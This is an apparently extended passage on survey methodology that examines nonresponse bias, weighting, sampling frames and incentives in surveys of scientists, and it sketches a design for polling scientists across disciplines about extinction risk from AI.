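Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested how much weighting helps. They collected more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and about 6 points with the best method they tried. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the calculated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but with the same raking method the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

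The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the statistical method. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Adjusting for age, education and other demographics removed 2.9 points. When Mercer and colleagues also adjusted for political traits such as party and voter registration, they removed 11.7 points, about half of the error.

For a poll about AI risk, the equivalent trait might be how much someone has thought about AI, or how often they use it. No census records how many physicists use AI every day, although a team can find out how many a country employs. Weighting *Nature*'s respondents to match the daily use in Google's survey would help only if Google's sample were more representative, which nobody has shown. A probability sample of scientists would provide a better figure, but the team could then ask that sample about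 extinction directly.

Some statistical methods try to correct survey results when people's opinions affect whether they answer. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, uses differences between willing and reluctant respondents to estimate how selection has shifted the results. In a US election survey, the correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most. Researchers would need to test whether the correction is substantial for questions about extinction. Open polls rarely provide the data for this test, because their organisers don't have to persuade reluctant people to take part.

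## How well have probability samples of scientists worked?

Some teams have compiled lists of scientists and surveyed a random sample of them, rather than running open polls, on subjects as contentious as abortion, vaccines and belief in God. Three-quarters of the scientists answered one of these surveys, while one in 45 answered another, which was about AI.

### How SciOPS recruits its panel

The Scientist Opinion Panel Survey (SciOPS), based at Arizona State University, is a standing panel like SciPinion's, but its organisers decided whom to invite. *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how they chose. From 2020, the team randomly selected universities from the "R1" group, the most research-intensive in the United States. It then copied the names and addresses of professors and PhD-level researchers from departmental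 websites. This gave about 12,000 people in biology, public health, geography, and civil and environmental engineering.

In 2022, the team sent these people four rounds of invitations to join a panel that would answer two surveys a year. The team offered them the survey results and an annual certificate, and 986 (7.7%) joined. It later added chemistry and computer science, which brought the list to about 18,500 names and the panel to 1,365 members.

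Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*, report on a SciOPS survey from autumn 2023. The team randomly selected 777 members, and 232 gave usable answers. As with Pew's panel of the public, the cumulative response rate also counts people who refused to join:

7.5% who joined × 29.9% who answered = 2.2%

Of every 1,000 scientists invited to the panel, 75 joined, and about 22 would have answered the survey if the team had sent it to all 75. The team chose at random which members to survey, so the 588 it didn't select don't lower this rate.

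The 2.2% rate is far below ESPAI's 15% and about half the lowest UCL figure. But most of the missing scientists turned down an invitation to join a panel, not a survey about AI. They didn't know what the later surveys would ask, and the first 986 members joined before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So researchers who find talk of AI risk silly had no obvious reason to refuse more often than anyone else.

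Opinions about AI could affect participation more directly at the second stage, when three in ten members answered. If 40% of respondents were concerned about some risk, concerned members could have been at most 4.9 times as likely to answer as the others. With a single selection step and a 2.2% response rate, the ratio could have been as high as 75.

Joining the panel may still be indirectly related to opinions. Chen and colleagues describe members as more prosocial and more committed to science communication, which might make them more worried about harm from technology or more optimistic about science. SciOPS has data that could help test this. In 2024, the team sent a COVID-19 survey to a sample of members and non-members from its original list. Depending on the invitation, 32% to 47% of members answered, compared with 6% to 8% of non-members. Chen and colleagues compare only the two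 groups' response rates, but comparing their answers would show whether joiners think differently, at least about COVID-19.

A panel also lowers participation. In two surveys in 2021, before the panel existed, the team wrote directly to scientists on its list, and 16% and 20% answered. In the surveys that Chen and colleagues describe, the panel's cumulative response rate has never been above about 3%. A panel makes repeated surveys quick, but a team with one set of questions would probably hear from more of the list by writing to people directly. The response to direct requests has also fallen, from 16% in one of the 2021 surveys to 8.8% in the 2024 COVID-19 survey, which used the same list.

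Members did not seem to avoid surveys on contentious subjects. About 34% answered a survey about surveys, 37% one about women's reproductive health and 38% one about vaccines. The wording of the invitation sometimes mattered more. In the survey about surveys, 44% answered when the invitation gave no information about the topic, but only 24% when it included about 90 words of detail. In the vaccine survey, the most detailed invitation had the highest response rate, though the differences could be due to chance. In the reproductive health survey, the response rate was 9.5 percentage points higher when scientists were asked to express their personal views than when they were asked to represent the scientific community. Like the trial of logos on ESPAI's invitations, these experiments measured only response rates.

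SciOPS now also lets eligible scientists sign themselves up. If the team mixes these volunteers with the people it recruited at random, the panel will become partly opt-in.

### What 232 answers can show

In the SciOPS survey about AI, 78% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about misinformation, 60% about over-dependence on AI and 24% about job losses. Even if people this concerned about misinformation had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would still be 64%, a clear majority.

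Arroyo-Machado and colleagues give a margin of error of 6.4 points. That is the usual figure for a simple random sample of 232 people, so it doesn't include nonresponse bias or the uncertainty that weighting adds. Results for a single discipline are much less precise. The margin for the 28 computer scientists is about 19 points, and a difference of less than about 25 points between them and the 31 chemists could easily be chance. Only four respondents worked in public health, so even if none of them were worried about something, more than half of the scientists in that field could be.

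The numbers for each field are also hard to reconcile with SciOPS's other surveys. *How Scientists View Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that in April 2023 the team surveyed 831 panel members in biology and public health, about 60% of the full panel. A random draw of 777 members should therefore have included about 470 of them and produced around 140 responses, but the AI survey's table shows 20. If nonresponse alone explains the gap, only about 4% of the biologists and public health researchers responded, compared with 70% of everyone else.

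Either the team selected far more people from the smaller fields than a simple random draw would, or the table has the wrong labels. According to the table's title, its figures are weighted, which makes the problem worse, because weighting should have restored biology and public health to their share of the list, about half. If the 20 answers are an unweighted count, each must represent so many scientists that the margin of error for the whole survey is nearer 12 points than 6.4. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues found only minimal differences between their respondents and the original list, but they acknowledge that biology and public health were less represented. The survey's results for individual fields aren't safe to use until someone resolves this discrepancy.

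The same survey included an experiment on question wording. Some respondents had to choose between leaving generative AI to private industry and banning its deployment until researchers had studied the consequences, and 50% chose the ban. When others were also offered a moderate option, 8% chose the ban. When the question began by mentioning ethical and unintended consequences, 55% chose the ban without the moderate option and 28% with it. The groups had 50 to 77 people each, but a 42-point drop is much too large to be chance. Random sampling does not prevent effects like this.

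### Ecklund's surveys of scientists and religion

Like extinction from AI, the existence of God is a contentious question outside most scientists' expertise. The sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund has surveyed scientists about religion since 2005. *Conflict Between Religion and Science Among Academic Scientists?* (Ecklund and Park, 2009) describes her first survey, which covered 21 elite US universities and seven disciplines: physics, chemistry, biology, sociology, economics, psychology and political science.

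Ecklund's team drew a random sample within each discipline, selecting 62% of the sociologists but 29% of the physicists and biologists, because using the same percentage for every field would have produced too few sociologists to analyse. The team weighted the combined results by discipline. Each sociologist has to count a little less than half as much as each physicist to correct for the uneven selection.

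Of the 2,198 scientists in the sample, 1,646 (75%) completed the 15-minute questionnaire, nearly all of them online and the rest by telephone. According to the team's description, quoted in *America's scientists reluctant to admit they're nonbelievers* (Sigmund 2012), a blog post hostile to the project, Ecklund first contacted each scientist with a personal letter containing $15 in cash, which they could keep whether or not they took part. The cash would have totaled about $33,000.

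At a response rate of 75%, the worst-case bounds around a reported 40% are 30% and 55%, compared with 6% and 91% at ESPAI's response rate. Even so, Christiano's ratio of 1.5 remains arithmetically possible.

Ecklund and Park chose elite universities because faculty there are more likely to influence their disciplines. Despite its high response rate, the survey therefore provides no direct evidence about scientists at other institutions or in industry.

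The Templeton Foundation, which funded the survey, is controversial among critics of religion, and some scientists distrust it. In a post, Sigmund accuses Ecklund of presenting her data to suit the foundation. One commenter who had taken part in the survey wrote that they would have returned the cash had they known where it came from. AI Impacts might attract similar suspicion, but three-quarters of Ecklund's sample answered, so a boycott could have affected only the remaining quarter.

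Ecklund's team later listed 61,020 biologists and physicists for a study in eight regions, including India, Turkey, France and the United States. *A Global Lab* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team surveyed 22,525 of them and that 9,422 (42%) responded. The response rate was much lower than in the first survey, but the study covered far more countries and included elite and non-elite institutions.

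### The questions that nonbelievers skipped

People who agree to take a survey can still skip its most contentious questions. In *Missing Data in Sociological Research*, Porter and Ecklund (2012) examined which scientists had left questions blank in the first survey. According to Sigmund, just over 10% skipped a question about their beliefs about God. More than 34% skipped one asking how their religious views compared with those of most Americans, on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The least religious scientists were the most likely to skip both questions.

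Both proposed explanations imply that the missing answers were not a random selection. Porter and Ecklund suggested that nonbelievers feared how the public might use their answers. Readers of Sigmund's post suggested, more simply, that someone without religious views can't say whether those views are liberal or conservative.

Even with a response rate of 75%, skipped questions could matter a lot. About 62% of the scientists in the survey were atheists or agnostics. In the extreme case that everyone who skipped the liberal-to-conservative question was one of them, atheists and agnostics would have made up only 42% of those who answered it.

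Questions about extinction from AI can have the same problem. A scientist who rejects ESPAI's assumption that machines will outperform humans at every task may leave the question blank, as an atheist did with the scale of religious views. If most of the scientists who skip the question are unconcerned, reported concern will be too high. Few of the AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round skipped questions, but geologists might do so more often.

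Porter and Ecklund also analysed written replies from people who had not taken part. Like the 12 explanations that AI Impacts received in 2024, these replies can't show how common each reason for refusing is.

### Surveys with closed lists

A survey can also invite everyone on a list and exclude everyone else. The European Research Council's *Use and impact of Artificial Intelligence in the scientific process* (2023) reports such a survey. The council, which funds research across Europe, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 14,829 of its projects for terms related to AI. After adding projects that its staff knew about and rechecking the list, it had 1,046 projects led by 1,034 people. It surveyed all the project leaders, and 300 (29%) answered.

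This survey covers people who had won a competitive European grant for a project that develops, uses or studies AI. Only 7% of the council's projects were on the list, so most of its grantees could not be invited. In autumn 2023, 88% of respondents thought it likely that AI would speed up science by 2030. That figure can't be applied to European scientists in general, because the council selected respondents for their involvement with AI.

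Aarhus University's *Survey on the use of generative AI in academic research* targeted a much broader population, researchers in all of Danish academia. The team collected email addresses from public sources and sent each person an individual link, which was required to take part. Forwarding the invitation to an enthusiastic colleague therefore doesn't add an uninvited respondent, and the team knows whom it has contacted. But it promised to delete the addresses and other identifying information when the survey closed, so any comparison of respondents with nonrespondents that needs individual records has to happen before then.

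Other teams have used lists of grant holders, university staff or members of scientific societies:

- *National science foundation grant awardees' perspectives on Article X and sexual harassment* describes a sample of 100 scientists from each of seven divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The team presented the survey as being about recent NSF policies and sent everyone a $10 gift card in advance. An average of 31 people per division answered, so a result for one division has a margin of about 18 points.
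- *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey with a single question: whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed their own colleagues. Answering took about ten seconds, but scientists at institutions without a coordinator couldn't take part.
- Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed a random sample of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Fellows and retired members answered more often than students, and Pew could correct for this because the membership list recorded who they were.
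- The James G. Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025) reports a survey of members of Sigma Xi, a scientific honour society. Of the 165 people who gave their age, 122 were 60 or over and only seven were between 40 and 59.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecklund, elite US universities, 2005–07 | 2,198 | 1,646 | 75% | $15 in advance |
| Ecklund, eight regions, 2011–15 | 22,525 | 9,422 | 42% | – |
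| COVID-19 question, 2023 | 20,085 | 6,807 | 34% | – |
| NSF grant holders, 2021 | 700 | 215 | 31% | $10 in advance |
| European Research Council, 2023 | 1,034 | 300 | 29% | – |
| Sigma Xi members, 2025 | 1,432 | 169 | 12% | – |

Payment in advance doesn't guarantee a high response rate. Ecklund's $15 payment was close to the NSF survey's $10, but her response rate was more than twice as high. Ecklund sent cash in a personal letter, offered a telephone interview and did her survey about 15 years earlier, when scientists may have received fewer survey requests. The surveys differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

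Few of the people on the Sigma Xi survey's list answered. The shortage of middle-aged scientists among those who did could reflect the society's membership or who chose to respond, and only data on the members' ages would show which. Even with that data, weighting would rely on seven people to represent scientists across two decades of their careers.

### Who counts as an expert?

Even if everyone answers, a survey's result depends on which scientists were on the team's list. In Ecklund's eight-region study, a majority of scientists in France identified as atheists, while 73% of those in Turkey were Muslim. A survey limited to either country would have given a misleading picture of what scientists in general believe about God.

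A survey's result depends on which population it covers. For example, researchers who publish mainly on climate are more likely than earth scientists in general to agree that human activity is warming the planet. If 95% of 200 climate specialists and 80% of 1,800 other earth scientists agree, an accurate survey of the specialists would show 95% agreement, and an accurate survey of everyone would show 81.5%.

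There is good reason to give specialists more weight on climate change, since they study the question itself. The equivalent group for extinction from AI is harder to identify, because most machine-learning authors don't study catastrophes, and the people who do may have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

SciOPS faced a milder version of this choice when it surveyed scientists about abortion. *Abortion Rights* explains that biologists and public health researchers were likely to have relevant professional knowledge, while engineers and geographers could offer the views of other highly educated scientists. Keeping the two groups separate lets readers see whether expertise makes a difference, and the team did not have to decide in advance whose opinion matters.

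None of these surveys provides an estimate of how likely scientists outside machine learning think AI is to cause human extinction. The European and Danish surveys were about AI in research. SciOPS came closer by asking scientists about the threats generative AI poses to society, but Arroyo-Machado and colleagues report no results on extinction.

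## What would a sound survey of scientists across disciplines look like?

A team that wants to report what US scientists in each discipline think about extinction from AI should decide which scientists its results will describe before it looks for names. Otherwise the results will describe whoever is on the list that is easiest to get.

"Scientists" could mean several groups. In 2021, 42% of scientists and engineers with doctorates worked at educational institutions, 37% at private companies and 15% at non-profits or government agencies, according to government figures cited in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023). A survey limited to universities therefore leaves out more than half of scientists and engineers with doctorates.

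The team settles for researchers with doctorates, including postdocs and staff scientists, at the roughly 150 US universities that spend the most on research. It picks eight disciplines: biology, chemistry, physics, earth science, engineering, computer science, psychology and economics. Computer science is included partly to allow comparison with ESPAI and the UCL survey. The results won't describe chemists at drug companies, and the team should state that next to the headline number.

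### Staff lists, publication databases and doctorate registers

Myers and colleagues show how to build a list from university websites. They hired people to copy the details of everyone with "professor" in their title at 158 universities, then spot-checked the files and sent them back for correction. This produced 262,343 email addresses. They sorted the addresses into 20 fields and four ranks, and invited a random half of the people in each combination of field and rank.

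Their rule was easy to apply, but it excluded staff scientists and included many people who hardly saw themselves as researchers. People in medicine and health made up nearly 45% of those invited but just under 30% of those who answered. Myers and colleagues suspect that professors with heavy clinical duties thought a survey about research didn't concern them. A geologist might react the same way to a survey about AI.

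A publication database covers more countries and employers. OpenAlex, a free one, uses software to work out which papers belong to which person, but the software can split one person into several profiles or merge different people into one. *OpenAlex* (2025) reports that duplicate profiles are common. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found 87 scholars with several identifiers and 72 with none. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes one merged "author" with 19,030 publications and notes that merging is especially bad for Chinese names.

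Errors in author profiles change people's chances of selection. Someone with two profiles is twice as likely to be invited, while 50 people who share a profile have one chance between them. The survey team can correct for duplicate profiles by searching for other profiles of each person it draws and halving the weight of anyone who has two. Shared profiles are harder to spot. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with independent records of the same researchers' work. The records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to them and 69.6% of those in Dimensions. An unconfirmed paper may still be correctly attributed, since the records may be incomplete.

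The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, has the best list of doctorate holders. NCSES's *SDR 2023 OMB Supporting Statement Part B* describes the list as a cumulative file of research doctorates awarded in the United States since 1920. NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)* used it in 2023 to sample 125,262 people from a population of about 1.2 million, and 65% responded. That rate is inflated because NCSES had dropped some people who didn't respond to several earlier rounds, but it is still far above the rate in most surveys of scientists.

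| | University staff lists | Publication databases | Doctorate register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in industry | Missing | Only if they publish | Included |
| Scientists trained abroad | Included | Included | Missing |
| People who have left research | Mostly missing | Included if they published recently | Included |
| Main source of error | Outdated pages, unusual job titles | Split and merged profiles | Missing or misreported degrees |
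| Open to outside teams | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

NCSES collects its data under a federal confidentiality law, so an outside team would probably have to persuade the agency to add a question about AI to its own survey. That would be the best option, but the team can't count on NCSES agreeing. The team therefore uses staff lists, extended to include postdocs and staff scientists, and removes duplicate entries for people who belong to two departments.

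### Why sampling papers favours prolific authors

A team using a publication database could also draw papers at random and invite their authors. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists who always write alone. Of these, 800 have written one paper each and 200 have written ten each. The prolific scientists are 20% of the people but wrote 2,000 of the 2,800 papers, so they would receive about 71% of the invitations.

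Suppose a fifth of scientists have ten papers each and the rest have one. If 10% of the prolific scientists and 30% of the others are concerned about extinction, the true share is 26%. A random sample of papers gives 16%, even if everyone answers, because it reaches prolific scientists more often. To correct this, the survey team divides each person's weight by the number of papers that could have led to an invitation. A scientist with ten papers then counts one-tenth as much as a scientist with one, and the weighted estimate is 26%.

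Co-authored papers complicate the weights. If the team picks one author at random from each paper, each author of a four-author paper gets a quarter of a chance. Someone with one solo paper and two four-author papers has 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 chances, so their weight is 1 ÷ 1.5.

AI Impacts and the UCL team avoided most of this problem by compiling a list of unique authors first. But a list of authors from a single year still favours people who publish often. Someone who publishes at ESPAI's venues every third year has a one-in-three chance of being on it. Researchers could ask respondents how often they publish there and give those who publish every third year three times the weight of those who publish every year, but weighting can't make up for the absence of people who never publish there.

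A list of people who work in a department doesn't depend on how much they publish, which is another reason to prefer it here.

### How many answers does each discipline need?

The team wants to report each discipline's share of concerned scientists to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of answers this takes is largest when opinion splits evenly:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 answers

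This assumes a simple random sample in which every answer counts equally. Real surveys usually need more. The *design effect* is the variance of a survey's estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample with the same number of answers. When it comes from unequal weights, it is roughly

number of answers × sum of squared weights ÷ (sum of weights)²

For 280 answers from the sample of papers, 200 with a weight of 0.1 and 80 with a weight of 1, the design effect from weighting is 2.3. They are therefore only as informative as 122 answers from a simple random sample.

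A survey that starts from a list of people can do much better. With a design effect of 1.2, which allows for modest adjustments within each discipline, the team needs 385 × 1.2 = 462 answers per discipline, about twice the SciOPS survey's total of 232. Across all disciplines, it needs 3,696.

The number of invitations depends on the response rate.

| Response rate | Invitations per discipline | Invitations in all |
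|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, as in the survey by Myers and colleagues | About 13,900 | About 111,000 |
| 15%, as in ESPAI's 2023 round | 3,080 | 24,640 |
| 30% | 1,540 | 12,320 |
| 50% | 924 | 7,392 |

The top row may be impossible, because Myers and colleagues found an average of only about 13,100 addresses per field. The team plans for a 30% response rate, which earlier surveys of scientists have reached, so it plans to send about 12,300 invitations.

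Comparing disciplines takes more precision than describing one. If the estimates for physicists and biologists each have a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. Eight disciplines also give 28 pairs to compare, so even if all eight held the same opinions, the team should expect one or two pairs to look significantly different by chance.

### Weighting the disciplines back to their true sizes

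Drawing the same number of scientists from every discipline gives earth scientists as much influence on the overall result as biologists, who might outnumber them ten to one (an invented ratio). To correct this, the survey team weights each answer by the number of scientists in that discipline divided by the number of them who answered.

| Discipline | People on the list | Answers | People each answer represents | Share concerned |
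|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30,000 | 462 | 65 | 15% |
| Engineering | 25,000 | 462 | 54 | 20% |
| Psychology | 12,000 | 462 | 26 | 30% |
| Chemistry | 10,000 | 462 | 22 | 15% |
| Computer science | 8,000 | 462 | 17 | 40% |
| Physics | 7,000 | 462 | 15 | 25% |
| Economics | 5,000 | 462 | 11 | 25% |
| Earth science | 3,000 | 462 | 6.5 | 30% |

The plain average of the eight shares is 25%. Weighted by size, it is 21.7%, mainly because biologists are numerous and less concerned.

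Sampling equal numbers from each discipline makes the overall figure slightly less precise. Its margin of error is about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 if the team had sampled every discipline in proportion to its size. But proportional sampling would have included only about 111 earth scientists, giving that group a margin of 10 points. The extra 0.4 points overall is worth accepting to get usable results for all eight disciplines.

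These margins cover random sampling error but not nonresponse bias. If 30% of the invited physicists respond and 40% of those respondents are concerned, the margin is 5 points, but the true share among all the physicists invited could be anywhere from 12%, if no nonrespondents are concerned, to 82%, if all of them are.

### Following up a random sample of the people who didn't answer

In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), Hansen and Hurwitz proposed reducing this uncertainty through *two-phase sampling*. The survey team first contacts everyone cheaply, then spends heavily on reaching a random sample of those who didn't answer. Spreading the same money across everyone who didn't answer would allow only a feeble second attempt at each person.

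Suppose the team invites 1,000 chemists by letter and email, and 200 answer. Of those, 80 (40%) are concerned about extinction. The team then draws 250 at random from the 800 who didn't answer. It telephones them, sends them a courier letter with a larger payment and offers them a shorter questionnaire. Of these 250, 100 answer, and 20 of those (20%) are concerned.

Simply pooling the answers gives 100 out of 300, or 33%. That is too high, because the 100 late answers have to stand for 800 people while the 200 early ones stand only for themselves. The usual estimate gives each late answer a weight of 8:

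(80 + 8 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 24%

The follow-up has cut the estimate from 40% to 24%.

The weight of 8 is the product of 3.2 and 2.5. The 3.2 follows from the design, because the team drew 250 of the 800 people. The 2.5 is there because only 100 of the 250 answered, and it assumes that the other 150 held the same opinions as those who did. Without that assumption, the follow-up indicates that about 320 of the 800 could be persuaded to answer and 480 could not, so the result depends on the opinions of those 480.

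| If the 480 persistent refusers are | True share concerned |
|---|---|
| All unconcerned | 14% |
| Half as likely to be concerned as the late respondents | 19% |
| Like the late respondents | 24% |
| Like the early respondents | 34% |
| All concerned | 62% |

The range from 14% to 62% is still wide, but without the follow-up it would have been 8% to 88%. The drop from 40% to 20% between early and late respondents suggests, but doesn't prove, that the people who refused twice are even less concerned.

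The correct response rate here is 52%, not 20% or 30%. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, explains that each late answer should be multiplied by the number of nonrespondents per person drawn into the follow-up. That number is 3.2 here, so the rate is (200 + 3.2 × 100) ÷ 1,000.

Smith describes a large American survey of public opinion. After about ten weeks, 2,171 people had not responded but might still be persuaded to. The survey team pursued a random half of them for about ten more weeks, and the final response rate was 70.4%. Late respondents were more likely than early ones to work full time and to have degrees and high incomes, but they didn't differ significantly by sex, race or marital status. Smith also describes a national survey on family growth whose second phase used the most productive interviewers and different payments.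 In that phase, 40% of the people pursued responded, which is the rate assumed for the chemists.

The follow-up makes the estimates less precise, because weights of 1 and 8 produce a design effect of about 2, well above the 1.2 in the original plan. If the team keeps to 1,540 invitations per discipline, with 308 early answers and 154 late ones, the margin for each discipline grows from 5 points to 6.4. Restoring the 5-point margin would take about 2,540 invitations per discipline, or 20,300 in all. The wider margin is worth accepting, because in this example the follow-up removes an error of up to 16 points and adds 1.4 points to the margin.

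### What gets busy professionals to answer?

Few experiments have tested ways to get more scientists to answer surveys, but many have done so with doctors, who are also busy, well paid and tired of questionnaires. The most useful finding is that doctors are more likely to respond if they are sent money in advance than if they are promised it for responding.

Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, tested this on the kind of people a second phase has to reach. They emailed 280 emergency physicians six times, promising $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire, and only 20 completed it. They then mailed a hand-signed letter to 200 of the others, with randomly chosen enclosures. The response rate was 8.8% with the letter alone, 23.3% with an empty debit card to be loaded with the $200 on completion,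 and 35.6% with a $2 bill. Each group had only about 50 people, so the difference between the bill and the card could be chance, but the difference between the bill and the letter alone almost certainly isn't.

Other trials agree.

- Wiant, Geisen and colleagues (2018), in *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks*, posted a questionnaire to cancer doctors. With a $50 cheque enclosed, 41% cooperated, compared with 29% when the cheque was only promised. The answers themselves didn't differ significantly between the two groups.
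- Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong (2010), in *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates*, found that a book token sent in advance doubled the odds of a response from British neurologists, while a promised token made no discernible difference.
- Wilson, Petticrew and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of a Financial Incentive on Health Researchers’ Response*, emailed 485 leaders of British health research projects. After two reminders, 27% of those promised a £10 voucher had answered, against 20% of those not told about it, a difference that could be chance.

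Wilson's trial is the closest to a survey of scientists. After the first email and four reminders, 35% had completed the questionnaire. A postal reminder, added as an afterthought, raised that to 48%. About a fifth of completed questionnaires came back on paper.

*Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 758 randomised trials in all kinds of populations. The odds of response were 2.3 times as high for postal questionnaires as for electronic ones, enough to raise a 10% response rate to about 21%. Telephone reminders roughly doubled the odds in postal surveys, though that estimate is imprecise. Shorter questionnaires increased response in both formats. Putting the word "survey" in an email's subject line reduced the odds by about a fifth.

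Edwards and colleagues also found that a more interesting topic raised the odds of response to electronic questionnaires by 85%. The survey team shouldn't use that method, because an invitation that dramatizes extinction might bring in more people but make the sample less representative, whereas cash appeals even to people who don't care about the subject.

*Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys* calls paying invitees in advance cost-prohibitive for mass distribution lists, which is a reason to invite 12,000 people carefully instead of emailing 111,000.

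The first phase therefore starts with a letter containing a little cash and a personal link, followed by emails. The second adds telephone calls and a $50 cheque. The letter and calls mainly serve to get scientists' attention, since most will probably still answer online. NCSES offers web, paper and telephone versions of its doctorate survey, and 96% choose the web.

### Three experiments inside the invitation

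To test whether people worried about AI risk were more likely to respond, the survey team can randomly assign scientists different versions of the invitation letter, then compare both the response rates and the answers.

| Feature | Half the invitations | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The future of AI" | "Possible benefits and serious harms of AI, including human extinction" |
| Sponsor named in the letter | A university | The university and an organisation known for its work on AI risk |
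| Cash enclosed | $2 | $10 |

The three features make eight combinations, each used in 1,540 invitations. Every comparison uses all 12,320 invitations, so testing three features takes no more people than testing one. The organisation has to be a real partner, and everyone should see a page naming both sponsors and the topic before the first question. People who received the vague letter can then leave before answering, and the team can count how many do.

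If 20% answer the first phase, each half will supply about 1,230 answers, and the two halves' results will rarely differ by more than 4 percentage points by chance. Suppose 25% of scientists are concerned, and they are as likely as the others to answer the vague letter. If naming extinction makes concerned scientists 1.3 times as likely as the others to answer, 30% of the respondents in that half will be concerned. The test should usually detect a gap that large, but it could easily miss the effect if concerned scientists were only 1.1 times as likely to answer.

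The payment test can also reveal something about the people who are missing. Suppose 15% of those sent $2 answer, and 45% of them are concerned. Of those sent $10, 25% answer, and 37% of them are concerned. Because the two groups were alike to begin with, the larger payment must have added another 10% of the people invited, and their opinions follow by subtraction:

(25% × 37% − 15% × 45%) ÷ 10% = 25%

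The people who answered only because of the extra $8 were much less concerned than those who would have answered for $2. This assumes that everyone who would answer for $2 would also answer for $10. The calculation also does not cover the 75% who would not answer for either amount.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of test on a survey about work. They could check the results because they had linked the survey to official records covering the whole population, including people who hadn't taken part. Participants and nonparticipants differed greatly, even after the researchers adjusted for observable characteristics, and the random payments revealed this bias without the records. The bias was harder to correct, and several existing methods gave ranges that were very wide or far from the truth. A new model that allowed for more than one hidden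 reason for taking part did better.

Reminders can serve the same purpose and cost almost nothing. Myers and colleagues randomly assigned professors in their survey to different rewards and to zero, one or two reminders. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a study based on that survey, reports that about 1.9% completed it with no reminders or rewards, and about 4.5% with two reminders and both rewards, a lottery entry and a vote on a charity donation. The reminders mattered much more than the rewards. The researchers got fewer answers because they didn't send everyone every reminder, but this let them estimate how selection had affected their results.

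### What the questionnaire should ask

The questionnaire should take about ten minutes, with the questions in this order:

1. What one thing, if anything, worries you most about AI? (Open answer.)
2. Before you received this invitation, how much had you thought about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe? (Four options, from "not at all" to "a great deal".)
3. How likely do you think it is that AI will cause the death of every human being before 2100?
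4. How likely do you think it is that, before 2100, AI will cause humanity to lose control of its future permanently, without everyone dying?
5. Had you heard of this survey or its sponsors before? How often do you use AI in your work?

The open question comes first so that the later questions don't influence people's answers to it. Questions 3 and 4 separate outcomes that ESPAI's wording combines, and neither requires people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. Respondents type a percentage and can use decimals, so someone whose estimate is 0.01% doesn't have to round it to 0% or 1%.

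Both probability questions also need the options "no opinion" and "I don't think a probability is a meaningful answer". A geologist who has never considered the matter may choose the first, and a critic like Dietterich may choose the second. Without these options, both respondents would have to invent a number or skip the question, and the team couldn't tell why.

These options change how the team should report its results. Suppose 400 physicists answer, 120 choose one of the two options instead of giving a number, and 84 give extinction at least a 10% chance. Those 84 are 21% of all the physicists who answered and 30% of those who gave a number. The team should publish both figures and use the 21% figure for any claim about "physicists".

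Question 2 measures prior interest. If 40% of early respondents but only 15% of late ones had thought about catastrophe "a great deal", interest clearly affected who answered the first letter. The team can then check whether interested people are also more worried, because their higher response rate biases the estimate of worry only if they are.

The second phase should offer a one-minute version with only questions 2 and 3, because scientists who won't spend ten minutes on a survey about AI may still answer a shorter one. NCSES's contact plan for its doctorate survey, *APPENDIX E.1*, includes a similar version limited to critical items.

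### A plan published in advance

A survey with eight disciplines, three experiments and several ways to weight the answers has hundreds of results that could be reported as the main finding. The team should publish its analysis plan before it sends the first invitation letter, so that readers can tell which result it set out to measure.

The plan should name one main result, such as the share of all respondents who give extinction before 2100 at least a 10% chance. It should also give the exact question wording, the rule for counting partial questionnaires, the response-rate formula and the weights. NCSES's weighting method is a good model. It corrects first for different sampling rates, then for people whose eligibility is unknown and for nonresponse. It then matches the sample to known population totals, and finally trims very large weights so that a few people can't dominate the result.

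The plan should also fix the date when the first phase ends and the method for drawing the follow-up sample. If staff could choose whom to telephone, they would pick people who seemed likely to cooperate. The plan should also commit the team to publishing the results of the three experiments, whatever the outcome, along with anonymised answers that record each person's letter, payment and phase.

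The survey team needs to keep the original list of sampled scientists until it has compared respondents with nonrespondents by discipline, rank and university. It can delete the names afterwards.

### What would it cost, and what should go first?

The unit prices here are rough assumptions, and the total leaves out the researchers' own salaries.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
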